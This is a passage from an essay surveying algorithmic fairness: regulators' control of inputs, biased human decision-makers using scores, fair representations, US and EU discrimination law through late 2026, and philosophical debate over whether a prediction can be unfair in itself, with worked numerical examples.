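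The regulator also has only one aim, which is to stop discrimination. She gives group B no extra weight, so the result does not help a government that wants firms to hire more people from B than a fair firm would. And she has to agree with the firms about what good work is. A firm that trains its model on managers' biased ratings could disclose everything and still pass the audit.

### Firms that care only about accuracy

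A hospital or a bank may bear no ill will toward any group but not care how its errors are distributed among groups. Liang and colleagues study a regulator who does care and who controls only the inputs. She can ban an input, make it coarser or add random noise to it. In 1997, for example, Berkeley administrators grouped applicants' test scores into bands before passing them to the law school's admissions committee, as part of an effort to influence whom it admitted.

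One of their examples shows when a regulator might withhold an input altogether. Half the people in each of two groups, Red and Blue, have the outcome. A test identifies them perfectly in the Red group but is right only 60% of the time in the Blue group. Calling the decision-maker a hospital, the error rates are:

| What the hospital receives | Errors, Red | Errors, Blue |
|---|---|---|
| No test results | 50% | 50% |
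| All test results | 0% | 40% |
| All results, with a random 40% of Red results reversed | 40% | 40% |

A regulator who cares only about the gap between the groups would rather withhold the test than release it. Suppose instead that she weights the gap by γ and adds it to the two error rates, so that a lower total is better. The total is 0.4 + 0.4γ if she releases the test and 1 if she withholds it, so she withholds it only if γ is above 1.5. Withholding the test is levelling down, since it makes Blue patients worse off too.

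The third row is better than the first for everybody, but only a regulator who knows each patient's group can achieve it. Liang and colleagues prove more generally that a regulator who may use group membership when preparing the inputs should never ban an input that would change some decisions in both groups. She can always do better by releasing it, with noise if necessary. She should add noise only if she cares more about the gap than about the errors of the better-off group.

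If the inputs are *group-balanced*, every such regulator would be making a mistake by banning the use of group membership. Inputs are group-balanced when each group's best rule gives that group fewer errors than the other group. This conclusion still appears in the published version of the paper (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2026).

Banning the use of group membership can therefore make it worthwhile to ban other inputs too. Liang and colleagues apply this to admissions tests. When colleges could consider race, someone free to adjust the inputs had no reason to exclude test scores. Now that American colleges may not consider race, excluding the scores may make sense to someone who cares enough about fairness.

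### Biased people with accurate scores

Judges and loan officers usually see a score and then decide for themselves. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, show that in this setting, hiding group membership from the predictor can leave a larger gap between the groups than including it.

Suppose a judge believes that defendants from group B are 20 percentage points more likely to miss court than similar defendants from group A, when the true difference is 5 points. The two groups are equally large. A group-blind score of 30% tells the judge about the average but not about the difference, so the judge concludes that the risk is 20% for A and 40% for B. A group-aware score contains evidence about the difference. In the paper's simplest case, the judge's new estimate of the gap is

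(δ + kΔ) / (1 + k),

where δ is the gap the judge believed in, Δ is the true gap, and k measures how much evidence the score contains relative to the judge's confidence. If k is 4, the judge's estimate falls from 20 points to 8.

If the court followed the scores automatically, the blind score would produce no gap and the aware score a gap of 5 points. With a biased judge, the aware score produces the smaller gap, and it also leads to more accurate decisions when there are enough data. The argument holds only if the judge is willing to learn. A judge who is certain about the difference would ignore the evidence, and one who simply dislikes group B would have no reason to act on it.

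Gillis and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 1,241 people guessed how well others had done on a math test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, and the average score of similar people. They earned more for accurate guesses. Some saw averages for men and women combined, and others saw separate averages. Women had done better than men on the test. Participants who saw combined averages rated women lower than men overall, while those who saw separate averages rated them about equally.

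These preliminary results support the model less directly than they seem to. Gillis and colleagues found that participants with combined averages gave similar ratings to men and women of similar age and education. The women in the data were less likely to have a degree, and participants apparently misjudged how education relates to math scores for each gender. Separate averages corrected this mistake but also widened the gap in ratings between otherwise similar men and women, in the women's favor.

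### What a modeler owes the user

The people who build a predictor often work in a different department or company from those who use it. Scantamburlo and colleagues hold the decision-maker responsible for the consequences of decisions. They say the modeler must supply a meaningful and robust prediction, along with all the information the decision-maker needs to take care of fairness.

The second duty is more demanding than it sounds, because a bank that wants equal selection rates needs to know how the scores are distributed in each group. If it wants equal true positive rates, it also needs to know how often people with each score repay in each group. The bank can achieve neither if the vendor gives it only the label "creditworthy".

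But this division of labor provides no safeguard against a user who doesn't want fairness. A company that sells an accurate, well-documented score to a landlord who discriminates has fulfilled both duties.

### Data that nobody can misuse

Some computer scientists have looked for protection that does not depend on the user. A trusted curator would transform people's records into a *fair representation*, and any model trained on the transformed data would be fair, whoever trained it and for whatever purpose. Zemel and colleagues proposed this in 2013, and many others have developed methods for it.

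*Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that the full promise cannot be kept. For demographic parity, suppose the curator reduces each loan applicant's record to a code of 0 or 1, and half of each group has each code. A hostile lender who sees only the codes has to accept equal shares of both groups. But at another branch, 70% of applicants from group A and 40% of those from group B may have code 1, and the same lender can favor A. Lechner and colleagues show that only decision rules that treat everyone the same guarantee parity for every pool of applicants.

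Equalized odds is even harder to guarantee, because it depends on the outcome as well as the pool. Suppose the transformed data allow perfect predictions of who will repay a loan and who will have a car accident. A hostile insurer could use the loan predictor to turn people away. This would satisfy equalized odds only if drivers who will have an accident repay their loans at the same rate in both groups, and likewise for drivers who won't. A hostile lender could misuse the accident predictor in the same way. Apart from trivial cases, the two uses can both satisfy equalized odds only if the groups have equal repayment rates and equal accident rates.

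*Fair Representation* (2021) gives a more hopeful result, a way to approximately guarantee seven fairness criteria for tasks the curator does not know in advance. The guarantee weakens as the data remain more informative, and it is exact only where the impossibility theorem for the criteria themselves no longer applies.

Either way, the curator protects people from hostile users by taking information away from all users, including a planner who would have used it to help group B. Lechner and colleagues also prove that no one can judge an input's effect on fairness in isolation, which is a problem for any law that bans inputs one at a time. The same input can make decisions fairer when added to one set of inputs and less fair when added to another, and the effect also depends on whether the user is hostile, wants only accuracy or wants fairness.

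### What American law forbids

American law restricts the use of group membership both to predict and to set thresholds.

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 makes it illegal to adjust scores on job-related tests, or to use different cut-off scores, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The ban was aimed partly at the US Employment Service, which had been converting scores on its aptitude test into percentiles within each racial group before sending them to employers. A hiring algorithm's score would probably count as a test under the Act, in which case an employer could not legally apply different thresholds to these groups.

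In lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids discrimination by race, sex, age and several other characteristics in any part of a credit transaction. Regulation B, which implements it, generally stops lenders from asking about race, except for purposes such as monitoring mortgage lending. Many lenders therefore could not train a group-aware model even if they wanted to. However, a statistically sound scoring system may use an applicant's age, as long as it does not treat being 62 or over as a negative factor.

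The Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had acted illegally by considering race in admissions. Colleges may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their life, but they may not give credit for race itself, which is what the planner with 60 places does when she lowers the threshold for group B.

The Constitution requires courts and other public bodies to provide equal protection. When a government treats people differently by race, judges apply *strict scrutiny*, which requires the government to show a compelling interest. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in 2020 that separate thresholds for Black and white defendants would probably count as different treatment by race, but that separate "tracks" would not. A predictor with tracks is group-aware, because it uses race to decide how much weight to give the other inputs.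 Hellman argued that the effect of race on any one defendant is then too indirect to count as different treatment.

Purves and Davis (2023), in *Should Algorithms That Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?*, reply with an example. A Black defendant and a white defendant have identical records, including two drug convictions. The predictor adds two points per drug conviction for white defendants but one for Black defendants, because the police target Black people more for drug arrests. Everything else in their records adds six points, and ten points means high risk. The white defendant scores ten and the Black defendant eight, so race alone determines which of them is high-risk, and that is hard to call indirect. Purves and Davis still think that tracks may be easier to justify than thresholds, even under strict scrutiny. A higher threshold for Black defendants leaves all white defendants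 relatively worse off from the start, whereas tracks can improve predictions for both groups.

If Hellman is right about the law, a public college could use a group-aware predictor but only a single threshold. In the example with 60 places, that is the worst combination for group B, which would get no places.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

American law has also discouraged *disparate impact*, which occurs when a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than another. The same 1991 Act that bans group-specific cut-offs sets out how a worker can prove it:

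1. The worker shows that a hiring practice disproportionately excludes a protected group.
2. The employer has to show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business.
3. Even then, the worker can win by pointing to an alternative that would serve the employer's needs with less harm to the group, if the employer refuses to adopt it.

Lenders have long worked under a similar rule. A lender whose model approves far fewer applicants from one group cannot lower the threshold for that group, so it can only change the model. It can train many versions with different inputs and settings, or penalize the gap in approval rates during training, and then pick a version that is about as accurate but has a smaller gap. To measure the gap, lenders often have to estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses. Race therefore influences which model the lender chooses, even though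 the model does not use race to score applicants.

The 2018 thesis advises against this, but the practice does little harm when several models are about equally accurate within each group, as they often are. If the lender gives up accuracy, the model may favor people who merely resemble the disadvantaged group, like the long-haired job applicants in Lipton and colleagues' example.

The Supreme Court has also distinguished between changing a test before and after people take it. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), it ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than others. But it said employers may consider in advance how to design a test that gives people of every race a fair chance. The law thus favors early changes to the test or the model over the late changes to the use of scores that the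 2018 thesis favors.

The law is less clear on how far an employer or school may go with early changes. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld a new admissions policy at a selective public high school in Virginia, which had dropped its entrance tests partly to admit a more diverse class. The Supreme Court declined in 2024 to hear the case.

Wilms and Heitz suggest that their Pareto frontier could help determine whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. A lender already close to the frontier has little room to improve. But the rules on the frontier use group-specific thresholds, so even a lender that falls well short of it may have no better legal alternative.

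### Enforcement in late 2026

The federal government has largely abandoned disparate impact. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing such claims in August 2026, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has removed disparate impact liability from Regulation B, which it writes. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on October 29 to restore that liability, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), a press release from one of the groups representing them. Theirs is the second lawsuit against the change, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

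Congress wrote the disparate-impact rule for employment into the 1991 Act, so an agency cannot repeal it, and workers can still sue if the agency declines to enforce it. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, also allows disparate-impact claims. Lenders that make other kinds of loans have much less reason under federal law to look for a less discriminatory model, unless the lawsuits succeed.

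The government has also restricted *special purpose credit programs*, the closest thing in lending law to a group-specific threshold. These programs let a lender offer credit to disadvantaged groups on terms that other applicants don't get. In June the CFPB withdrew its guidance on how to run them, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026). In August seven federal agencies withdrew a 2022 statement encouraging them, as Volkova (2026) reports in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*. Rouzer adds that the changes to Regulation B now prohibit certain kinds of these programs.

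A lender that wants to lend more to a disadvantaged group therefore has fewer legal ways to change its decision rule, and a lender that does not want to is under less pressure to change its predictor. Supporters of the 2018 thesis might welcome this reduced pressure, but they assumed that somebody would adjust the thresholds instead.

### The rules in Europe

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation forbids organizations to process data about race, ethnicity, religion, health and some other sensitive matters, except on limited grounds such as explicit consent. A lender may therefore be unable to check whether its model works equally well for different ethnic groups.

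The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, created an exception for providers of "high-risk" systems, which include many hiring and lending systems. These providers may process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but they have to show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They also have to restrict access to the sensitive data, not share them with other parties, and delete them once they have corrected the bias.

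This exception lets a provider use ethnicity while building and testing a model, but it does not let a bank set a different threshold for each ethnic group. It therefore favors pre- and in-processing, as American law does. For a supporter of the 2018 thesis, the exception is useful mainly because it lets a provider check calibration within each group and find where the model needs better data.

Data on sex are easier to collect, but the law still limits their use. A ruling by the EU's Court of Justice has barred insurers since the end of 2012 from charging men and women different premiums, even where their risks differ. The court has also allowed employers only limited preferences for women. In 1995 it rejected a German rule that automatically favored women over equally qualified men, and in 1997 it accepted one that made exceptions for individual circumstances. A lower threshold for women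 would go further than either rule, because it would favor some women over better-qualified men.

### What a ban on thresholds costs

Suppose the law forbids the college with 60 places from using group membership in its decisions, so it cannot set a different threshold for each group. It can rank test-strong applicants first, as an accurate group-blind predictor recommends, or it can alter the predictor so that grade-strong applicants come first. Either way, more applicants rank first than there are places, so the college draws lots among them.

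| | Places for B | Successes, B | Successes, A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-aware predictor, 30 places reserved for B (illegal) | 30 | 21 | 24 |
| Accurate group-blind predictor, one threshold | 15 | 7.5 | 36 |
| Predictor altered to favor grades, one threshold | 26 | 18 | 17 |

A planner who counts a success in group B twice values the second row at 51 and the third at 53. She should therefore choose the altered predictor, although it is wrong about which applicants are more likely to succeed. Equity irrelevance fails because she can't use group thresholds, which had allowed her to leave the predictor alone.

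The theorem still holds, since it assumes a planner who may set thresholds by group. But as advice to an American employer, lender or college, the thesis is incomplete at best. An institution that follows only half of it, keeping the predictor accurate but applying one threshold to everyone, may do less for a disadvantaged group than one that ignores it.

The table also shows how much is lost under the ban. The illegal policy in the first row gives group B more places than the altered predictor does, and it produces more successes in both groups, 45 in total instead of 35. Lawmakers who forbid it may have good reasons, such as a conviction that a college should never judge an applicant by race. But if they also tolerate altered predictors, colleges can pursue the same goal by a method that is harder to detect and leaves both groups with fewer graduates.

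How group B fares depends on how much the planner cares about it. If she values a success in B at less than about 1.8 times a success in A, she will keep the accurate group-blind predictor, and B will get 15 places.

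## Can a prediction be unfair in itself?

The planner in the 2018 and 2020 papers values fair predictions only for their effects, which some philosophers think is a mistake. If a prediction can be unfair before anybody acts on it, a modeler who leaves fairness entirely to the decision-maker may already have done something wrong. Philosophers of science argued about a similar division of labor in the 1950s.

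### A vaccine for children or monkeys

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists cannot accept or reject a hypothesis without making an ethical judgment. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

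Rudner set aside the easier argument that scientists make value judgments when they choose which problems to study. Critics could reply that this choice comes before the science begins. Supporters of the 2018 thesis can say the same about choosing which outcome to predict, such as illness instead of health costs.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require value judgments, and concluded that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose tests on a sample make it 99% likely that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. A doctor wants to give it to a child, and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. If a safe dose is worth 1 and an infected dose costs L, using the vaccine is worthwhile when the probability p that it is safe satisfies

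p > L / (1 + L).

If L is 999 for the child and 49 for the monkey, the cut-offs are 99.9% and 98%. At a 99% probability that the vaccine is safe, the vet should use the batch and the doctor should not. A scientist who reports only "safe" or "unsafe" will therefore mislead either the doctor or the vet. Always applying the strictest standard would be too strict for every other use. The scientist should instead report the 99% and let each apply their own cut-off.

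This is the same reasoning as in the bank's lending rule. If we replace the doctor and the vet with two planners who value groups differently, Jeffrey's advice becomes the 2018 thesis that the planners should use the same probabilities and different thresholds. Jeffrey's scientist reports probabilities because other people will use them for different purposes. Equity irrelevance goes further in one respect, because Rambachan and colleagues' planner keeps her welfare weights out of the prediction even though she makes both the prediction and the decision.

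Rudner had anticipated this kind of reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 99% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99%, so the same problem arises again. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses. But he counted this objection among the weightiest difficulties for his view, and admitted that these difficulties "may be fatal". Another was that physics textbooks present their laws without attaching probabilities to them.

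Rudner's rejoinder is a serious problem for anyone who builds predictors, because a modeler must choose a dataset, a class of models and a stopping point for training. Suppose two equally accurate models give the same applicant a 64% and a 73% chance of repaying a loan. A modeler who delivers one of them to a bank has accepted it in Rudner's sense, and that model's errors may fall mostly on one group. The college that could use only one feature was in a similar position, since the planner who gave group B extra weight had reason to accept a different predictor. Rambachan and colleagues' planner avoids the problem because, instead of settling on one model, she averages over all the possibilities, weighted by how likely she thinks they are, which a bank that buys a finished score cannot do.

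Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends a version of Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. Makers of risk tools face a similar constraint. A company that converts probabilities into a ten-point scale has to decide which differences in risk are worth reporting.

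Even if Rudner is right, the values in his argument concern the consequences of mistakes. The modeler has to make ethical judgments because somebody may rely on the prediction. This does not show that a prediction nobody relies on could be unfair. Rudner's remedy was for scientists to be precise about their value judgments, which a modeler can do without changing the predictor.

### Better predictions for disadvantaged groups

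Lazar and Stone (2023) argue in *On the Site of Predictive Justice* that predictions have to meet a moral standard of their own. They reject the "minimalist" view, close to the 2018 thesis, that modelers should concentrate on performance and leave social costs to policymakers. They also reject the "maximalist" view that we should forget criteria for algorithms and build just societies instead. Under their principle, a model is unjust if someone could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without disproportionately reducing its performance for advantaged ones.

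Suppose a disadvantaged group makes up 10% of the population, and a modeler can choose among four models:

| | Error rate, advantaged group | Error rate, disadvantaged group | Error rate overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 10% | 18% | 10.8% |
| Trained on more records from the disadvantaged group | 10% | 12% | 10.2% |
| Trained with extra weight on the disadvantaged group | 11% | 14% | 11.3% |
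| Random errors added for the advantaged group | 18% | 18% | 18% |

If the modeler can get the extra records, Lazar and Stone should choose the second model, and so should supporters of the 2018 thesis. The fourth model equalizes the error rates by levelling down. The disadvantaged group gains nothing from this, so the principle gives no reason to prefer that model.

The two sides disagree only if the modeler cannot get more records and has to choose between the first and third models. A modeler who wanted the lowest overall error would keep the first. The third lowers the disadvantaged group's error rate by four points and raises the other group's by one. Lazar and Stone would probably prefer it, though their principle does not specify how much lost accuracy for the other group is disproportionate. A planner who gives the disadvantaged group extra weight might also choose the third model,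 but only if it led to better decisions. Lazar and Stone think there is a reason to choose it that does not depend on those decisions.

That reason starts from an empirical claim. People who design sensors, censuses and medical studies have routinely treated advantaged groups as the normal case. The resulting models work worse for everyone else, which helps sustain the injustice that caused the problem. Modelers should therefore prioritize disadvantaged groups, to remedy past injustice and avoid adding to it.

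Only avoidable underperformance counts fully as an injustice. Exam-monitoring software works worse for people with darker skin, partly because lighter skin is the default for cameras, and designers can do something about that. But a model may make more mistakes about one group simply because more of its members are close to the cut-off. Lazar and Stone regard this as an innocent statistical artefact, which makes the injustice less serious. It is more serious when the cause is itself unjust, or when a powerful organization, such as a government, endorses the model.

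Lazar and Stone give two reasons of their own for separating predictions from decisions. Officials often justify a decision by pointing to the prediction behind it, which becomes circular if we judge the prediction by the decisions it leads to. Modelers might also adjust predictions to get the political results they want, bypassing the democratic process. Lazar and Stone therefore suggest testing a model across a range of reasonable thresholds and leaving the choice of threshold to people with the authority to make it. They accept that fair decisions matter more than fair predictions, but see fair predictions as the particular responsibility of those who design and deploy models.

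Lazar and Stone's principle does not rule out every bad predictor. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a malicious designer who ignores white defendants' records so that the court will never detain any of them. The predictions for Black defendants are as accurate as the data allow, so the model satisfies the principle even though Black defendants lose out. Lazar and Stone present their principle as a necessary condition for justice, so they could add another condition to cover this case.

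*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares two ways for police to decide where to patrol. One uses an algorithm that predicts crime from past records, and the other uses a camera system that detects crimes as they happen. Both track crime patterns and, in an already unjust society, burden some groups more than others. The algorithm still seems morally worse, and the paper argues that neither predictive justice nor the other leading theories can fully explain why.

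### Two rooms of coins

Hedden, in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), considers eleven statistical criteria and argues that fairness requires none of them, except perhaps calibration within groups. In his main example, people in two rooms each have a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads. The predictor uses this number as its score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. Nobody could make better predictions, and the predictor doesn't use information about which room a person is in, so Hedden considers it plainly fair.

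Suppose room A has 12 coins with a 75% chance of heads and 8 with a 12.5% chance, while room B has 10 coins with a 60% chance and 10 with a 40% chance. We should expect ten heads in each room.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins predicted to land heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predictions of heads that are right | 75% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
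| Average score of coins that land heads | 69% | 52% |
| Average score of coins that land tails | 31% | 48% |

The predictor is calibrated, but every row in the table differs between the rooms. The impossibility theorems cannot explain this, because the base rates are equal. Hedden concludes that fairness does not require these criteria, because a fair predictor can violate them, although a violation may still be evidence of unfairness. He defends calibration by arguing that without it, the same score would be stronger evidence about people in one group than in another.

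The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Hu's objection that an imperfect predictor cannot be calibrated for every possible group. For example, the people whose 60% coins will land heads form a group, and calibration would require a score of 100% for them. But nobody can identify that group in advance. Hedden needs calibration only for the groups that matter, and designers can use multicalibration to approximate it for many overlapping groups at once. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, rejects the calibration requirement altogether, based on our views about decisions made without algorithms.

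Lazar and Stone agree that the coin predictor is not unjust, but argue that this is because nothing is at stake and nobody in either room has suffered an injustice. If people played repeatedly for prizes, the predictor would start to seem less fair. We could also suppose that the people in room B have less predictable coins because somebody wronged them. Grant describes a real case of this kind, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes. Disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, so a reliable borrower in a poor neighborhood has difficulty proving that they are reliable.

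The coin example shows that unequal error rates alone don't make a prediction unfair, but it doesn't show that they are harmless when injustice has produced them. Either way, Hedden's criterion of calibration within groups gives a planner no reason to give up accuracy, because the most accurate predictor that uses group membership already meets it.

### One standard or two?

Beigang argues that predictions and allocations need separate standards, and gives two examples. In the first, an employer believes that women are generally incapable of hard work and therefore marks down a female applicant, but hires her anyway because her record is so much better than her rival's. The outcome is just even though the employer's belief is biased. In the second, an employer correctly believes that applicants whose parents work at the company will be more productive. He therefore hires few non-Christians,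 because many of them are children of recent immigrants and are less likely to have a parent at the company. If jobs should go to people with talent and diligence, this outcome is unjust despite the accurate prediction.

Another example shows what Beigang would do about a biased predictor. The predictor uses only neighborhood to predict crime, and it gives everyone in one area a score of 20% and everyone in the other a score of 80%. The example has four white and four non-white people, and two in each group commit a crime. Three of the white people live in the low-scoring area, and three of the non-white people live in the high-scoring one. Among those who commit no crime, the average score is 20% for white people and 50% for non-white people.

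Beigang recommends predicting more accurately for non-white people and leaving the decision rule alone. In his data, a more accurate predictor that uses ethnicity removes the bias without any fairness constraint. If we replace each score with the actual crime rate for people of the same ethnicity in the same area, the average score in both groups becomes 33% for those who commit no crime and 67% for those who do.

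This works partly because the base rates are equal. Beigang judges the predictor by equalized odds but leaves open whether that is the right standard for predictions in general. If it were, equalized odds would rule out every imperfect calibrated predictor when base rates differ, which would conflict with the 2018 thesis.

Kuppler and colleagues, in *From fair predictions to just decisions?* (2022), use "fairness" for predictors and "justice" for the rules that allocate goods. An allocation rule is just if it follows a well-justified principle based on equality, desert, need or efficiency. A predictor is fair if its errors are not systematically related to people's characteristics, recorded or not. A bank that lends to the people most likely to repay may therefore have a just rule but an unfair predictor, if the predictor underestimates women's chances of repaying. Kuppler and colleagues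 see little room for moral debate about the predictions, and no conflict between making them fair and making the decisions just.

This is close to the 2018 thesis and has the same weakness. An imperfect predictor's errors will always be related to something nobody recorded, such as how determined a borrower is to repay, so modelers can reduce those errors but not eliminate them. When a simple model can become more accurate for one group only by becoming less accurate for another, somebody has to make a moral choice about the predictions.

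Scantamburlo and colleagues think that only a whole decision system can be fair or unfair, so COMPAS does not discriminate until judges use it. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports them. If officials used COMPAS to choose who receives helpful services instead of who goes to jail, a higher false positive rate for Black inmates would no longer seem unfair to those inmates. We therefore cannot tell whom an error harms until we know how people will use the prediction.

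The example is less of a problem for Lazar and Stone. Whether a false positive is good or bad for someone depends on the decision, but a predictor that cannot distinguish high-risk from low-risk members of a group will serve that group badly in almost any use.

### Equal concern

In *Algorithmic fairness and resentment* (2025), Babic and Johnson King argue that fairness depends on how much a decision-maker cares about people from one group relative to another, not on the outcomes for each group. They draw on the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who analyzed resentment as a response to people who fail to show us goodwill.

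According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theorists look for unequal concern in the ratio of false positives to false negatives, and treat a difference in that ratio between groups as prima facie evidence of unfairness. In ProPublica's counts, the ratio is 1.5 for black defendants and about 0.8 for white defendants. A court that worried less about wrongly suspecting black defendants could produce such a gap.

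But the same cut-off applied to both groups here, and a single cut-off can produce unequal ratios without any difference in concern for the groups. In the coin example, the predictor makes three false positives for every false negative in room A and one for every false negative in room B. The ratio is therefore weak evidence of unequal concern unless we also know the groups' base rates and how risk varies within them.

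Babic and Johnson King, like the 2018 thesis, place attitudes to fairness in the decision-maker's utility function. Their view fits less easily with welfare weights, however. A planner who values a success in group B 1.2 times as much as one in group A might seem to care more about people in B, though she could answer that she cares about everyone equally and that a degree does more for people who start with less.

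### Can a belief wrong someone?

Philosophers also disagree about whether a belief can wrong a person even if the believer never acts on it. Suppose a waiter expects a small tip from a diner because of the diner's race, but serves the diner as well as everybody else. Those who think beliefs can wrong people say the diner has a legitimate complaint about what the waiter thinks, just as we might feel wronged on learning that a friend had suspected us of theft. A related view, *moral encroachment*, is that we need stronger evidence for a belief when more is morally at stake. This extends Rudner's argument from scientists to everyone.

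Opponents reply that only actions can wrong people, or perhaps also the ill will or carelessness that sometimes lies behind a belief. If the evidence supported the waiter's expectation, a duty not to hold it would be a duty to ignore evidence. People also do not choose their beliefs as they choose their actions, and Beigang uses this point to distinguish predictions from decisions.

Ma, an ethicist of belief, and Valton, a machine-learning scientist, propose extending this debate to AI. They suggest that COMPAS may wrong people through its "predictive beliefs". Beigang thinks that such systems have no literal beliefs but do represent facts about people, and that these representations can be biased.

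A score differs from the waiter's belief in two ways that weaken the analogy. The diner objects to how another person regards them, but COMPAS is software and has no attitude toward a defendant. A score also describes a risk, and hearing that 30% of people with similar records reoffend is less insulting than hearing that you will. But designers choose their predictors, so they cannot excuse a biased one as involuntary. A defendant's complaint is therefore more plausible when it is about the people who chose the predictor, or about a judge who believes the score.

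### A score that nobody uses

The positions are easiest to tell apart when a prediction has no effects. Suppose a student trains a model, purely out of curiosity, to predict which residents of her city will commit a crime. The model overestimates the risk for Black residents by ten percentage points at every score and is accurate on average for white residents. She never checks for this error, which she could correct with a variable she already has, and she deletes the scores without showing them to anyone.

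| Position | Is the student's model unfair? |
|---|---|
| Jeffrey | No. It gives poor estimates, but that is not a moral fault. |
| Scantamburlo and colleagues | No. It affects nobody, so it is neither fair nor unfair. |
| Hedden | Yes. The same score means different things for the two groups. |
| Kuppler and colleagues | Yes. Its errors depend on race. |
| Beigang | Yes. Its predictions are biased, whatever anyone does with them. |
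| Lazar and Stone | Probably, but only slightly. She could have improved it for a disadvantaged group at no cost to the other. |
| Babic and Johnson King | It depends on whether she failed to check because she cared less about Black residents. |

Hedden explicitly allows for a predictor that serves only to satisfy curiosity. The other verdicts are inferences, and some are uncertain. Beigang introduces the standard for predictions because biased beliefs can lead to discriminatory decisions, and here there are no decisions. MINT Lab, Lazar and Stone's research group, says their thesis allows moral criticism of a model independently of its downstream effects. But Lazar and Stone count the absence of stakes as one reason why there is no injustice in the coin case, and a deleted file cannot help sustain or remedy injustice.

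It is hard to identify anyone wronged by the deleted scores. The model has a defect that would make using it unfair, but calling the model itself unfair adds little. If the student was indifferent to errors about Black residents, the fault lies in her attitude.

Suppose she publishes the scores instead. No court, employer or lender uses them, but people in the city become more suspicious of their Black neighbors. This harm does not come from any official decision. Scantamburlo and colleagues could count each neighbor's behavior as a decision based on the prediction, and Lazar and Stone could say that the model helps to sustain an unjust picture of Black residents. Both could then criticize the student for publishing a model she could easily have corrected.

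Something similar happens with search engines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sweeney found that results pointing to an arrest record came up 25% more often when people searched for Black-sounding first names than for white-sounding ones. People who read these results may never make a formal decision about the person they searched for, so there may be no decision rule to correct. The search company can still change what its system predicts or displays.

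## Does better prediction always help disadvantaged groups?

Supporters of the 2018 thesis expect more accurate prediction to improve both efficiency and equity. In the example with 60 places, the planner who favored group B got more successes from B and more in total when she used the better predictor. But the example assumes that she controlled the thresholds, that her predictions did not change how anyone performed, and that she took the differences between applicants as given, whatever their cause.

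### Fair treatment and unequal results

In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Kasy and Abebe (2020) distinguish fairness from equality. Most fairness criteria require equal treatment for people of equal "merit", where merit is whatever the decision-maker wants to predict, such as productivity. Equality concerns how outcomes that matter to the people affected, such as income or time in jail, are distributed across the whole population.

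They measure unfairness by the gap in predictive parity, Northpointe's criterion, and inequality by measures such as the variance of people's outcomes or the gap between the groups' average outcomes.

In a version of one of their examples, a firm gains by hiring anyone with more than a 50% chance of being productive. Groups A and B are equally large, and 80% of group A and 60% of group B are productive.

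| | Firm knows only each applicant's group | Firm predicts perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Productive share of those hired, A and B | 80% and 60% | 100% and 100% |
| Share hired, A and B | 100% and 100% | 80% and 60% |
| Variance of outcomes (job = 1, no job = 0) | 0 | 0.21 |

Better prediction makes the firm fair by the standard of predictive parity. It also creates a 20-point employment gap and leaves 30% of applicants without a job.

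The result depends on the firm being free to hire fewer people. If it instead had to fill 70 jobs from 50 applicants in each group, and knew only each applicant's group, it would hire all 50 from A and 20 from B, or 100% and 40%. With perfect predictions it would hire 80% and 60%, so the same improvement in accuracy would narrow the gap. When the number of places is fixed, as in the 2018 theorem, better prediction changes who gets a place but not how many people are turned down.

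In two other examples from the paper, inequality rises while the predictor stays the same. When a government ends a subsidy for hiring from a poorer group, a firm stops hiring that group's less productive members. Predictive parity improves, but the variance of outcomes rises from 0.19 to 0.5. When a regulator imposes predictive parity on another firm, it complies by turning away the less productive half of one group, and nobody gains. Both examples count against predictive parity as a goal, but not against accuracy.

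Kasy and Abebe also applied their measures to ProPublica's data. They estimated how much a COMPAS score above 4 adds to a defendant's time in jail, and compared the actual scores with two alternatives. In one, they lowered every Black defendant's score by one point and raised every white defendant's by one. In the other, they gave a 10 to everyone who reoffended within two years and a 1 to everyone else.

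| Scores | High scorers who reoffended, Black and white | Average days in jail, Black and white | Racial gap in days | Spread of the middle half of defendants, in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted by race | 67% and 55% | 49.1 and 36.9 | 12.2 | 23.8 |
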